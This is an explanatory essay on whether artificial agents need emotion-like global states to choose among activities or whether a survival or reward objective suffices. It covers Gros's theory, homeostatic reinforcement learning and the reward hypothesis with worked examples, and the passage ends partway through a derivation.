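# Do artificial agents need emotion-like states to choose what to do, or is optimising for survival enough?

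## The problem of choosing what to do next

Behaviour selection is the task of deciding which of several possible activities to pursue now, and when to stop. Animals face it constantly, since a rat that is busy eating is not watching for cats. Robots and software agents face it as soon as they can do more than one useful thing without an operator's instructions. Over the long run, the problem becomes how to divide time among activities, which the physicist Claudius Gros (2009) calls the motivational problem in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*. Researchers disagree about what an agent needs to solve it. Some think it needs something like emotions, internal states that set its whole mode of behaviour. Others think a clear objective is enough, even if the objective is only to stay in working order.

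The running example is a small robot with a battery that runs down and motors that fail above a certain temperature. It has stored the location of one charging station. A room off the corridor is unexplored and may contain a second charging station, a hot boiler, or nothing. At any moment the robot can go and charge, stand still to cool down, or look into the room, but it can do only one of these at a time.

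### From battery level to reward

Charge and temperature are the robot's survival variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for it to keep working. Gros names battery status as the classic case for a robot and blood sugar as one for an animal. He extends the idea to a chess program, whose only survival variable is its chance of winning. Keeping such variables near their target values, or set points, is called homeostasis. If the robot's set points are 80 per cent charge and 40 degrees, its drive measures how far it is from both together. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an outcome as rewarding to the extent that it lowers the drive. Ten minutes at the charging station therefore brings a large reward when the robot's battery is nearly flat and almost none when the robot is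 already at its set point.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. "Over time" hides a decision. In the standard set-up, which Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, lay out in their survey, the agent looks for a policy (a rule that leads from situations to actions) with the highest expected value of

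r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₃ is the reward three steps from now, and γ is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.001 if γ is 0.5, and by about 0.9 if γ is 0.99. The discount factor therefore sets the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices.

Changing how heavily an agent discounts future rewards can reverse its best decision. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) models a robot that shuttles between a charging station and a work site about 85 seconds away, and whose work is worth less the later it is done. When the discount factor was above roughly 0.9979 per second, the robot's work was worth more in total if it kept returning to charge. Below that figure, the same robot in the same building did better to work until its battery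 was flat and then stop for good. At 0.9979, work loses half its value in about five and a half minutes. Charging fully at every visit was not always best either. With a discount factor of 0.9997, the model's best charging time was 1,219 seconds, which fills about a quarter of the battery, and simulations gave 1,170 seconds.

The robot can exploit the best option it already has by driving to the known charging station, or explore by entering the unexplored room to learn about it. Exploring uses up charge, so it raises the drive at once, while any benefit, such as finding a nearer place to charge, arrives later and gradually. A robot with a horizon of a few minutes would never go in. A long horizon might be enough to make it explore, or it might also need a separate reward for exploring. Moerland and colleagues distinguish extrinsic reward, which depends on things in the world such as food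 or energy, from intrinsic reward, such as curiosity, which depends on the agent's own history and its current model of the world. Gros thinks that an agent without emotional states could only maximise its chances of survival, and would waste its opportunities whenever survival is not at stake.

An agent can choose badly even with good estimates of what each activity is worth. Suppose a robot values charging and exploring almost equally. It sets off for the charging station, a small change in a sensor reading makes exploring score higher, and it turns towards the room, then turns back. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, call this dithering, and they list what a good selection mechanism must do to avoid it and related faults. The most strongly supported option should win, other things being equal.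 The losing options should not affect the robot's movements, and the choice should be quick even when the options have almost equal support. Once an option has won, it should keep control even if its support drops somewhat below the level it needed to win.

The robot can do all this without a part that compares the options and picks one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose definitions appear in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, distinguishes behaviour, which an observer sees between agent and environment, from the mechanism inside the agent that produces it. Several sensor-to-motor links running side by side can produce sensible switching. An observer who sees the robot break off and go to charge therefore learns little about its internal mechanism, including whether it has anything like an emotion.

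### The marks of an emotion-like state

An emotion-like global state is an internal condition that outlasts its trigger and changes perception, learning and choice together, without itself being a goal or an action. According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, animal researchers use the suffix "-like", as in "fear-like", to avoid taking a position on whether the animal consciously experiences the state.

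*A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) tries to make the idea testable by describing properties that separate emotion states from reflexes in any species. If the robot's motors overheat in the corridor and it nearly shuts down, a robot with only a reflex stops, cools and carries on as before. A robot that enters a state of caution spends the next half hour driving more slowly, checking its temperature more often, staying closer to the charging station and learning more from each bad outcome, even in a cool room where nothing is wrong.

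The first thing to look for in such a robot is persistence, meaning that the state outlasts whatever set it off. Fruit flies that receive a series of unpleasant air puffs stay restless after the puffs have stopped. The second is what Anderson and Adolphs call generalisation, which means that many different triggers can cause the state and that it can have many different effects, some of them in situations unrelated to the trigger. Honeybees that experimenters had shaken hard went on to treat ambiguous smells more pessimistically. The state should also scale in intensity, and a stronger version may bring different behaviour as well as more of the same, as when a prey animal freezes at a distant predator and runs from a close one. Finally, the state has valence, meaning that it is positive or negative. Opposite states push behaviour in opposite directions, most simply towards something or away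 from it.

Researchers can measure these properties. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, the longer flies had been isolated or shaken, the more their behaviour in an open arena changed, and most of the treatments had ended before the test began. *Examining affective structure in chickens* applies the same four properties to birds, using their preferences between places.

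Anderson and Adolphs add what they call an acid test, which is the most useful part of their framework for machines. They base it on the fruit fly's body clock. When geneticists altered the central clock, the timing of many bodily rhythms shifted together, but when they altered a single output of the clock, only that output changed. An engineer can test the robot in the same way by manually raising its caution variable. The variable is a central state if speed, sensor checks, learning and distance from the charging station all shift together, and just a speed setting if only the speed changes.

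The robot that Prescott and colleagues built passes part of this test. It gathers small cylinders in an arena, and a single number represents the background level of dopamine, a brain chemical that affects how readily actions start. At low values the robot slowed down and eventually failed to start moving, and at high values its movements included parts of actions it had not selected. The number affected every choice, but the experimenters set it for each run, and nothing that happened in the arena could change it. It also affected how the robot selected actions rather than how it learned.

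The boundary between emotions and other internal states is partly a matter of choice. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, excludes hunger and thirst because they are not about anything in the environment, and moods because they are not tied to a short episode. Twelve years earlier, he and Anderson had used hungry flies, whose taste neurons respond more strongly to sugar, to illustrate how an emotion state alters perception. Adolphs now grants that the cut-off may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery". For questions of control, the extent of a state's effects matters more than its label. A low battery reading that only sends a robot to charge acts as a drive. It becomes a candidate for an emotion-like state if it also changes what the robot notices and how fast it learns, and if those changes persist after the battery is full.

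The philosopher Andrea Scarantino makes a more basic complaint about the list of marks. Commenting on a later version in Adolphs and Andler (2018), *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, he calls the entries "folk psychological platitudes", meaning that they record what people already believe about emotions. He is right about where they come from, and Adolphs and Andler say they found them by going through ordinary examples. They also say that an emotion need show only most of the marks, which leaves room for argument over borderline cases. But the complaint matters less for robots, because an engineer can check whether a state lasts and how far its effects spread, regardless of where the marks came from.

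Goals, plans, displays and feelings are easy to confuse with emotion-like states. A goal is something to bring about, such as a full battery, whereas an emotion-like state such as caution changes how the robot pursues whatever goals it has. A plan lays out the steps for reaching a goal. Adolphs and Andler point out that fear gives an animal a motive to get away from a predator but leaves other processes to work out whether to turn left or right. A display is an outward sign, such as a red lamp that lights up when the robot's motors are hot. Anderson and Adolphs insist that imitating the expression of an emotion does not supply the state behind it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that battery depletion can play a regulating role in an artificial agent if it is part of the control system, but that a mere text description of it cannot, unless the description actually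 steers attention, planning and action. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion. Anderson and Adolphs treat feelings in humans as one effect of the central state, alongside behaviour and bodily changes, so an animal or a machine might have the state whether or not it feels anything.

### Necessary, useful or unavoidable

Three separate claims tend to run together in arguments about emotion and control, and evidence for one often turns up as support for another.

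The boldest claim is that no agent can select its behaviour well without emotion-like states. Gros comes close to this when he concludes that human-level intelligence based on logical reasoning and a survival instinct alone is "probably not possible". One good counterexample would refute the claim, and *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) may provide it. At each moment, the paper's controller chooses from the commands that keep the battery above a minimum, picking the one closest to what the robot's task calls for. Both in simulation and on real wheeled machines, the robots explore freely while they have enough energy and go to recharge when they run low. The controller needs no lasting mood or alarm to do this.

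The robots' behaviour is strong evidence that switching between two activities takes no emotion. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because the designers set exploration as the task rather than having it arise from the robots' need to keep their batteries charged. A defender of Gros could also object that he was writing about highly developed systems with a wide range of behaviour. That is fair, but the defender would then have to say in advance how wide the range must be. It is harder to show that emotion-like states are necessary, because an agent that fails without them may simply be badly designed. Showing this would take a proof, or a long record of well-built agents that lack such a state, fail in the same way, and recover once someone adds it.

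A more modest claim is that emotion-like states are useful to bounded agents, meaning agents with limited information, time, memory or computing power. Adolphs gives the example of a charging tiger. Anyone who stopped to think would be eaten, so it helps to have a state that takes control of behaviour. He connects this with the "interrupt mechanisms" described by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Similarly, caution could spare the robot from recalculating the risk of every movement. If this is right, experiments should show that emotion-like states improve performance when resources are limited, and the improvement should shrink as the robot gets a faster processor or better sensors. A mechanism that worked as well with the same resources, but lacked the marks of an emotion-like state, would be evidence against this explanation.

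Another claim is that emotion-like states arise in any good optimiser, whether or not anyone designs them in. A precedent from control theory is the principle that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Keramati and Gutkin cite it to argue that regulating the body requires learning, but their argument does not involve emotion. A survey, *Artificial Emotion* (2025), holds that emotion-like behaviours emerge "organically" when agents learn from direct feedback. By Seth's distinction, such behaviours do not establish that the agents have emotion-like states. A proper test would train many agents on a plain objective, search inside them for a variable with the marks of an emotion-like state, and then disturb that variable to see whether several outputs change together. Finding capable agents with no such variable would refute the claim. Supporters could also make the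 claim trivially true by counting any memory as emotion-like, so the experimenters need to settle their criteria before they look.

Taken literally, the last claim implies that emotion-like states are necessary, at least for optimisers. If every good optimiser ends up with them, one good optimiser without them would disprove both that claim and the claim that they are necessary. The two views still differ in what they advise engineers to do. On Gros's view, somebody has to build the emotional layer, because a survival objective will not produce it. If the states arise by themselves, an engineer only has to state the objective and train the agent.

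### What makes a comparison fair

The obvious experiment is to compare an agent that has an emotion-like state with one that doesn't, but the comparison is unfair if the second agent follows a weak rule. Many robots, for example, recharge whenever the battery falls below a fixed threshold. Wawerla and Vaughan report that in their earlier work on a surveying task, a threshold that adapted to circumstances did better than the fixed one, and a rule that maximised the rate of energy intake did much better than both. A robot whose caution raised its threshold after a bad trip might well beat the fixed rule too, but that would only show that adapting helps, which neither side disputes.

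Both agents therefore need the same information, including information about the past. An emotion-like state is a kind of memory, because the effect of the overheated corridor persists after the agent enters the cool room. A rival that sees only the current sensor readings has a disadvantage unrelated to emotion, so it needs a memory of the same size to use in some other way. Both agents also need equal computing power for each decision and for training. Otherwise, one may win only because it has more computing power.

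Tuning is the condition experimenters can most easily overlook. Prescott and colleagues set by hand the weights that determine how strongly each action competes for control, and earlier studies had already found a dopamine setting, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the model selected actions well. When dopamine was set far from its baseline, the same robot with the same wiring sometimes got stuck in what they call a "behavioral trap". Comparing the tuned robot with an untuned rival would therefore mostly measure the effect of tuning. Each agent should get the same number of practice runs to tune its settings, and then be tested in buildings not used for practice.

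The two agents also have to optimise the same score over the same time horizon. When future rewards are steeply discounted, Wawerla and Vaughan's best-performing robot runs its battery flat and never moves again, but it would rank last if the robots were scored on survival time.

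## The argument that survival alone leaves an agent without reasons to explore

In five papers between 2009 and 2021, Gros argued that a survival instinct and good reasoning are not enough for an agent to decide how to spend its time. The papers differ in detail, but they share an argument with five premises:

1. Survival variables define a survival instinct, which is the task of keeping them within their limits.
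2. An agent with no other motive could only maximise its chance of surviving, either now or over the foreseeable future.
3. That is a poor use of time and energy when survival is not at stake.
4. The agent cannot calculate what would serve it best over a lifetime, because information, computing power and decision time are all scarce.
5. Emotional states supply strategies, such as exploring out of curiosity, that tend to serve it well over a lifetime without that calculation.

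If all five are true, an agent with a wide range of behaviour needs emotional states, or something that works in much the same way.

### What a survival instinct rewards

A survival instinct is easy to program. Gros would reward actions that raise the agent's estimated chance of surviving and penalise those that lower it, much as Keramati and Gutkin reward a fall in the drive. If the small robot is beside its charging station and exactly at its set points, every trip moves it away from those points and is penalised. A robot that learned only from these rewards and penalties would stay where it is and never look into the unexplored room.

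The agent stays put because it only learns from the immediate effect of each action. But the second premise also covers an agent that adds up its chances of surviving over the foreseeable future, and that agent may behave quite differently. Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, says that exploring without a goal might lead an animal to a shelter for next winter or to extra food for hard times, both of which would help it survive. An agent that planned as far ahead as next winter would already have a reason to look for shelter, provided it could estimate the odds of finding one. Some of his other examples are harder to reduce to survival. Socialising, for instance, improves an animal's chances of finding a mate. But robots have no offspring, so for them the argument rests mostly on the premise that the consequences of a choice over a lifetime are too hard to calculate.

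### Three layers of motivation

Gros describes a pyramid of motives with three layers. The bottom layer is the survival instinct, made up of primary drives such as hunger, which come from the genes and keep the body working from day to day. Above it, emotional control sets longer-term goals and strategies, and takes over once survival is secure. The top layer consists of motives that people acquire from their culture. Gros's example is violin music, which brings joy to some people and distress to others, with no marked genetic preference. The bottom layer dominates in simple animals, while the upper two dominate in humans. Gros believed that human-level artificial intelligence would need all three.

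The layers overlap more than they would in a pyramid. A year later, Gros added that instincts also contribute to an animal's long-term success, by keeping it alive through one short period after another, and that emotions can help it survive from day to day.

His argument is stronger when he distinguishes why a motive evolved from what it makes an animal want. Evolution favoured hunger and curiosity because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but a curious animal looks behind a rock to see what is there. Something similar could happen with robots. A company might test a hundred designs, keep the ones that ran longest without a breakdown, and find that all of them sought out new places. The company would have chosen the robots for survival, but the robots themselves would be pursuing only novelty.

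Gros distinguishes emotional control from the many automatic processes that regulate the brain and body without anyone noticing. He calls a process neutral if it switches on whenever the conditions for it arise, however often that happens. Emotional control, by contrast, has a preferred level of activation. Too much or too little activation produces a negative learning signal, and the agent learns to behave in ways that restore the preferred level. For example, an angry person tries to become less angry, and success reinforces whatever the person did, whether that was shooing away a fly or settling a quarrel with a spouse.

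The small robot could have a counter for unfamiliar sights, with a preferred level of five an hour. Under neutral control, each unfamiliar sight would make the robot learn faster for a while, and an absence of them would have no effect. Under emotional control, a morning beside the charging station would leave the counter at zero and produce a negative signal. The robot could then have enough reason to look into the unexplored room, even though doing so would use some of its charge. Gros describes a similar arrangement, in which a network that monitors its own sensory input could get "bored" when too little input registered and "stressed" when the input never stopped.

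This method can produce curiosity, but it does so by giving the robot another set point, its rate of new experiences, to regulate alongside its charge and temperature. In 2010 Gros came close to conceding this when he described emotions as homeostasis at the level of behaviour. Someone who thinks a clear objective is enough could accept the whole scheme as a longer list of targets.

Gros would object that the counter must do more than feed into a decision like any other input. For him, true emotional control shifts the settings of large groups of neurons at once, as neuromodulators do in the brain, which makes his idea close to an emotion-like global state. Gros proposed the preferred level of activation, a separate idea, as a working hypothesis in 2009, and said that overall there was no direct clinical evidence for it.

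### The cost of calculating a lifetime

Gros illustrates why calculation fails with a Stone Age tribe looking for a place to settle. The tribe has neither the time nor the information to work out how much game it would catch at a site over the coming months, how many roots and vegetables it would gather, or how likely a forest fire was. Instead, its members head for places that look welcoming, such as a savannah with patches of forest or a small stream with sheltering rocks. This feeling of welcome draws on a tiny part of the available information and takes almost no time, yet it has a large effect on how well they live.

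Gros later strengthened the point with arguments about computation. In *Emotional control* (2011), he says that prediction and gathering information are generally NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases quickly. In *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (2021), he adds that most complex systems are chaotic, so the computing time a forecast needs grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. Prediction is even harder in a society, because each member has to predict what the others will do while they are doing the same, and a gain in brainpower on one side cancels a gain on the other.

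These are good reasons to think that no agent will ever calculate the best course for its whole life, but weaker reasons to think that it needs emotions, because every practical agent uses approximations. An agent needs only decent answers to the cases it meets, not to the worst cases that hardness results describe. In reinforcement learning, the usual approximation is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Once the agent has learned it, looking up a value takes almost no time. Gros describes the emotional basis of decisions as "the biological counterpart to the value function", which suggests that an agent with a value function already has a good part of what he says emotions provide.

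On Gros's account, the tribe's shortcut came from natural selection, which over many generations favoured people who liked the right places. Designers or a long period of training could give a robot similar preferences. The liking for streams and shelter is also only a preference. An emotion-like state would last after the stream was out of sight and change how fast people learn, but a preference need not do either.

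Gros has another argument that does not depend on computing power. Reasoning can show an agent how to reach a target but cannot supply the ultimate target, so an agent with reasoning alone would have no goals. This is true, but the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman finds it uninteresting. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), he says that people who argue that intelligence needs emotions are sometimes only defending the truism that action needs motives and choosing needs preferences. The claim is empty if "emotion" covers every goal and preference, and Sloman thinks it is false if the word means a state in which one part of a system disrupts another, since such states often get in the way of sensible decisions. Gros's position lies between these, but his argument about reasoning supports only the truism, since a robot can also get a target from an owner who tells it to map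 the building.

### Matching experience to a character

For years Gros's theory included little about how an agent would divide its time. In 2011 he suggested that an animal should aim to balance its behaviours instead of spending as much time as possible on one, such as foraging. He turned this idea into a formula in *A generic framework for task selection driven by synthetic emotions* (2019) and developed it in the 2021 paper. He calls the model time allocation via emotional stationarity (TAES). "Stationarity" means that the agent keeps switching between activities while the overall proportions of its experiences stay the same.

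The agent in the model can play Go or chess on the internet, or join a chat room. After each activity, it classifies the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. Winning is satisfying. A game is boring if the program's estimate of its chance of winning stays high throughout, say above 70 per cent. It is challenging if the program often had to consider many promising moves, or if its chance of winning fell very low for a while. Over many games, the agent learns how often each activity leads to each kind of experience. The designer gives the agent a "character", which is a preferred mix of the three kinds, and the agent chooses how often to do each activity to bring its overall experience as close as possible to this mix.

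To measure closeness, Gros uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If P is the share of an experience that the character calls for and E is the share that the agent actually gets, the divergence is

D = P₁ ln(P₁/E₁) + P₂ ln(P₂/E₂) + P₃ ln(P₃/E₃)

with one term each for satisfaction, challenge and boredom. It is zero when the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise. It grows without limit if an experience that the character calls for almost never happens.

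Gros gives no worked numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. The agent's character is 0.5 satisfying, 0.3 challenging and 0.2 boring. In the same order, Go scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and chess scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A game of Go earns 3 credits and a game of chess earns 2.

| Share of games that are Go | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring | Divergence from character | Credits per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
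| 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.157 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.044 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.034 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.097 | 3.0 |

An agent that maximises only credits will always play Go once it knows what both games pay. Gros's agent plays each game half the time, which matches its character exactly but earns half a credit less per game than always playing Go. Playing Go 80 per cent of the time would earn more but leave a divergence of about 0.034 from its character.

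Gros also suggests ways to bring credits back in. The agent could give more weight to credits from activities that suit its character. A credit from Go would then count for more than one from chess, because Go suits the agent better: playing only Go gives a divergence of 0.097, compared with 0.157 for playing only chess. Alternatively, the desire for reward could become another criterion with its own preferred share.

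The model can also respond to short-term runs of luck. If the agent meets a series of weak opponents, 45 per cent of its last 20 games might be boring, compared with the target of 20 per cent set by its character. Gros treats this 25-percentage-point gap as an emotional drive, and the agent can narrow the gap by choosing Go, which is boring less often than chess.

### An objective by another name

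Gros presents TAES as an illustration that someone could program, and does not claim that it matches particular processes in the brain. *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria* (2021), which its journal labelled "Hypothesis and Theory", reports no simulation and no data. Gros sketches an experiment in which people would take a character test and then divide their time freely among several similar tasks. The results would fit the model if people's choices brought them the mix of experiences that matched their characters. Such a result would be hard to interpret, though, because people who simply tired of each task would also spread their time around. The experiment would have to show that people with different characters divide their time differently, in the way that the formula predicts.

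The model also fits poorly into an argument against explicit objectives, because it has one. Gros writes that the agent's "overall objective function" is to align its experience with its character. The 2019 paper assumes that there is generally no common scale for comparing the expected benefits of different activities, but then supplies a number that ranks every possible mix of them. Renaming satisfaction, challenge and boredom as criteria A, B and C would not change the agent's behaviour.

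The model does show that an agent may need a different kind of objective from a fixed payoff for each activity. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove that no fixed reward can express some goals that depend on how often an agent does each thing. In the example of the two games, if one game has a higher payoff, the best policy is always to play that game. If the payoffs are equal, every mix is equally good, so no pair of fixed payoffs makes an even split the only best policy.

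But Zahavy and colleagues also show that ordinary reinforcement learning can reach such goals if the reward changes with the agent's record. One of their methods, applied to the two games, gives a higher reward for the game the agent has played less. If 80 per cent of its recent games were Go, chess earns 1.18 and Go earns 0.95, so the agent turns to chess. If only 20 per cent were Go, Go earns 1.27 and chess 0.93. If the games were evenly split, both earn 1. A plain reward-seeking algorithm can therefore do the balancing that Gros assigns to emotions. The same method covers what the paper calls pure exploration, where the goal is to spread the agent's visits as evenly as possible.

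Engineers who train language models have met the same problem. According to *GFlowRL* (2026), training that maximises reward tends to settle on the single best-scoring kind of response. The paper's alternative makes better responses more frequent without discarding the others. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) train a model to produce different categories of output in proportions that the engineer specifies. They measure any mismatch partly with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. These target proportions closely resemble Gros's character. He was right that it can make sense to optimise a distribution of activities, but this part of his theory works just as well without emotions.

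### Exploration as an extra

TAES does little to produce curiosity, even though the argument for it began there. The formula can only choose among activities the agent has already scored, and the agent can only score an activity by trying it. Gros leaves the search for new activities to an "explorative component" that a designer could add.

Without that component, the agent has the same fault he found in the survival maximiser. Suppose the chat room opens when the agent is already playing each game half the time. Its divergence is zero, the lowest possible value, so it has no reason to go in. An agent whose activities match its character badly has a similar problem. If its character were 0.2 satisfying, 0.2 challenging and 0.6 boring, its best option would be to play Go about 14 per cent of the time, which leaves a divergence of about 0.31. A more boring pastime would help, but the formula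 only adjusts how much time the agent spends on activities it already knows. The designer could add novelty to the list of experiences in the character, since the framework allows new criteria. The agent would then explore because novelty was part of its objective.

Gros uses the chat room to show that hand-made rules do not carry over to new activities, because an agent that compares games by its rate of winning cannot judge a conversation. But his own tests for boredom and challenge have the same limit, since they depend on the chance of winning and the number of promising moves. He says they suit two-player games in which both sides see everything and luck plays no part, so someone would still have to write a test for whether a conversation is boring.

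The agent also lacks emotion-like states in the sense Gros had in mind a decade earlier. Boredom in TAES is a label on a finished game. It influences which game comes next, but it does not change how the agent plays or how fast it learns. In 2010 Gros warned that treating emotions like ordinary inputs would not lead to "true synthetic emotions", because these have to change the settings of the whole system. Boredom in TAES does not do this, although in 2021 he called TAES a first step towards true synthetic emotions. The later papers explain how an agent can divide its time, but they do so without the global state described in the earlier papers, which had not explained how that state would divide the agent's time.

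### From evolution to necessity

Much of the argument that agents need emotion-like states rests on how the brain works. In 2009 Gros wrote that evolution had taken the route of emotional control and that "no alternative routes are presently known". In 2011 he suggested that any universal intelligence, meaning one that can take on almost any task as humans can, may need emotional control. His reason was that it regulates both learning and the choice of goals in the advanced intelligences that exist.

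Gros has mammalian brains in mind, and mammals inherited their basic brain design from common ancestors. They are therefore close to a single case, which can show that a method works but not that it is the only one that would. He also points out that neuromodulators occur throughout the animal kingdom and probably came before higher cognition. If so, intelligence evolved in animals that already had emotional control, and we would find the two together even if intelligence did not depend on it.

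The same goes for his observation that more intelligent species seem to have more emotional states. He argues that an animal that only sleeps and forages has little use for dozens of moods, whereas one with many options needs many ways to weigh them. He infers that a machine more intelligent than humans would need even finer shades of emotion. But intelligence and the number of emotions could both depend on something else, such as brain size or the complexity of social life.

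Sloman criticises a similar inference by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both intelligence and emotion, and Damasio concluded that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman replies that two abilities can rely on a shared mechanism without either relying on the other. In 1981, he and Monica Croucher had made the related argument that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that can interrupt or alter its other processes when something urgent happens, and that these mechanisms make emotional states possible as a side effect. Some readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions. Gros also starts from limited resources, but Sloman's version shows that this premise is not enough to establish Gros's conclusion.

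### The robot in the corner

In 2011, Gros also predicted that advanced artificial intelligences would probably have true synthetic emotions, and speculated that superhuman ones might be more emotional than people. He found it implausible that a "hyper-intelligent robot" would be "waiting emotionless in its corner" until its human boss called it to work.

The part about waiting now looks weaker, because most present AI systems do nothing until somebody gives them a task, and their developers want it that way. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for the models to pursue on their own. The models are supposed to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes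 of their own*, argues that AI agents differ from organisms in this respect, because they currently act for purposes that others impose on them, while living things have their own. Shea thinks that AI systems could come to have their own purposes too.

It is harder to say whether present systems have emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that language models' internal representations of emotion affect what the models write but, unlike fear in a person, do not reorganise how they process information.

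Gros could reply that his forecast concerned machines that have to keep a body working and set their own goals. He left open whether any other kind could reach human-level intelligence, and he expected ordinary AI to remain commercially successful without emotions. But he described ordinary AI as a collection of specialised programs, such as a chess program that cannot steer a car. A single language model handles mathematics, programming and conversation, and it still gets its goals from outside. General ability has turned out to be easier to separate from self-chosen goals than he expected.

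Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six language models a memory but no task, and ran each model three times for ten cycles. None of them sat idle. In every run, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. This is weaker evidence of spontaneous curiosity than it seems, because the prompt told every model that it was an agent "designed for continuous exploration". Szeider also ran the models with little randomness, which makes it less surprising that some of them behaved similarly each time.

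An experiment at MIT bears more directly on Gros's claim that exploring is useful when nothing is at stake. Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) and InternetUA's *ШІ-агентів залишили наодинці без жодних завдань* (2026) report that researchers put 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a virtual island without a specific task. Over 30 hours the agents invented challenges for themselves, such as climbing the highest peak. Six discovered that they could throw a block further by releasing it mid-jump, which the researchers had not expected. When the researchers later set specific tasks, the island agents generally did better than identical ones that had never been there.

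That supports Gros on the value of exploring, but counts against his view that somebody has to build an emotional layer before an agent will explore. The agents may still have had emotion-like states, because they had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could have picked up some version of whatever makes people explore.

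## The argument that a stated objective is enough

People who disagree with Gros can accept that exploring is useful, but reply that if it helps an agent reach its goal, the goal already gives the agent a reason to explore. A designer who has stated the goal properly therefore doesn't need to add anything.

The broadest basis for this argument is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes him as holding that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If Sutton is right, a designer can express any goal as a reward. The hypothesis does not specify what abilities an agent would need to earn that reward.

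In *Reward is enough*, Sutton and three co-workers (Silver et al., 2021) make the bolder proposal that an agent maximising almost any simple reward in a rich enough world would have to develop most of the abilities we call intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to tell good nuts from bad ones, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might end up studying tides, persuading people to help and founding a company. The paper names battery life and survival as goals that could force an artificial agent to master an equally wide range of tasks, which is nearly the opposite of Gros's view.

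Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It found new opening moves, learned to balance attack against defence and played safe when it was ahead. So a single objective can produce varied behaviour. But AlphaZero could go on learning after any number of losses, and an animal can't go on learning if it fails to survive. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything.

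The paper lists emotions, along with memory and imagination, among the abilities that readers might try to explain as means of gaining reward. On this view, an agent may well develop something like fear without anyone having to build it in.

### Reward as relief from a need

Silver and colleagues mostly leave open where an animal's rewards come from. Homeostatic reinforcement learning fills that gap. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin give each need its own dimension in a space and calculate the drive as the distance from the body's state to its set points:

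d = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current level of a survival variable, and each h* is its set point. n and m determine how the deviations combine. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the current levels and the set points. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its drive is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. Drinking 2 units would bring the drive down to 3.61 and earn a reward of 1.39. Eating 2 units would bring it down only to 4.12 and earn 0.88. So the animal drinks, and its next choice comes out differently:

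| Energy and water deficits | Drive | Reward for eating 2 | Reward for drinking 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5.00 | 0.88 | 1.39 | Drink |
| 3 and 2 | 3.61 | 1.37 | 0.61 | Eat |
| 1 and 2 | 2.24 | 0.00 | 1.24 | Drink |

The animal switches between activities without a mood or a rule about taking turns. In the last row, eating brings no reward because it would carry the animal 1 unit past its energy set point, which is as bad as being 1 unit short. If the food were a long walk from the water, an animal that looked only at the next reward would waste its day walking back and forth. One that looked further ahead would take into account how far it would drift from its set points on the way, so it would stay longer at each place.

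Looking ahead is where reinforcement learning comes in. Keramati and Gutkin proved in 2014 that an agent which maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set points. The proof is short. Each reward is one drive minus the next, so every drive after the first appears twice in the total, once with a minus sign and then, one step later and discounted, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

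r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent can't change d₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase the left side only by reducing the sum of later drives on the right.

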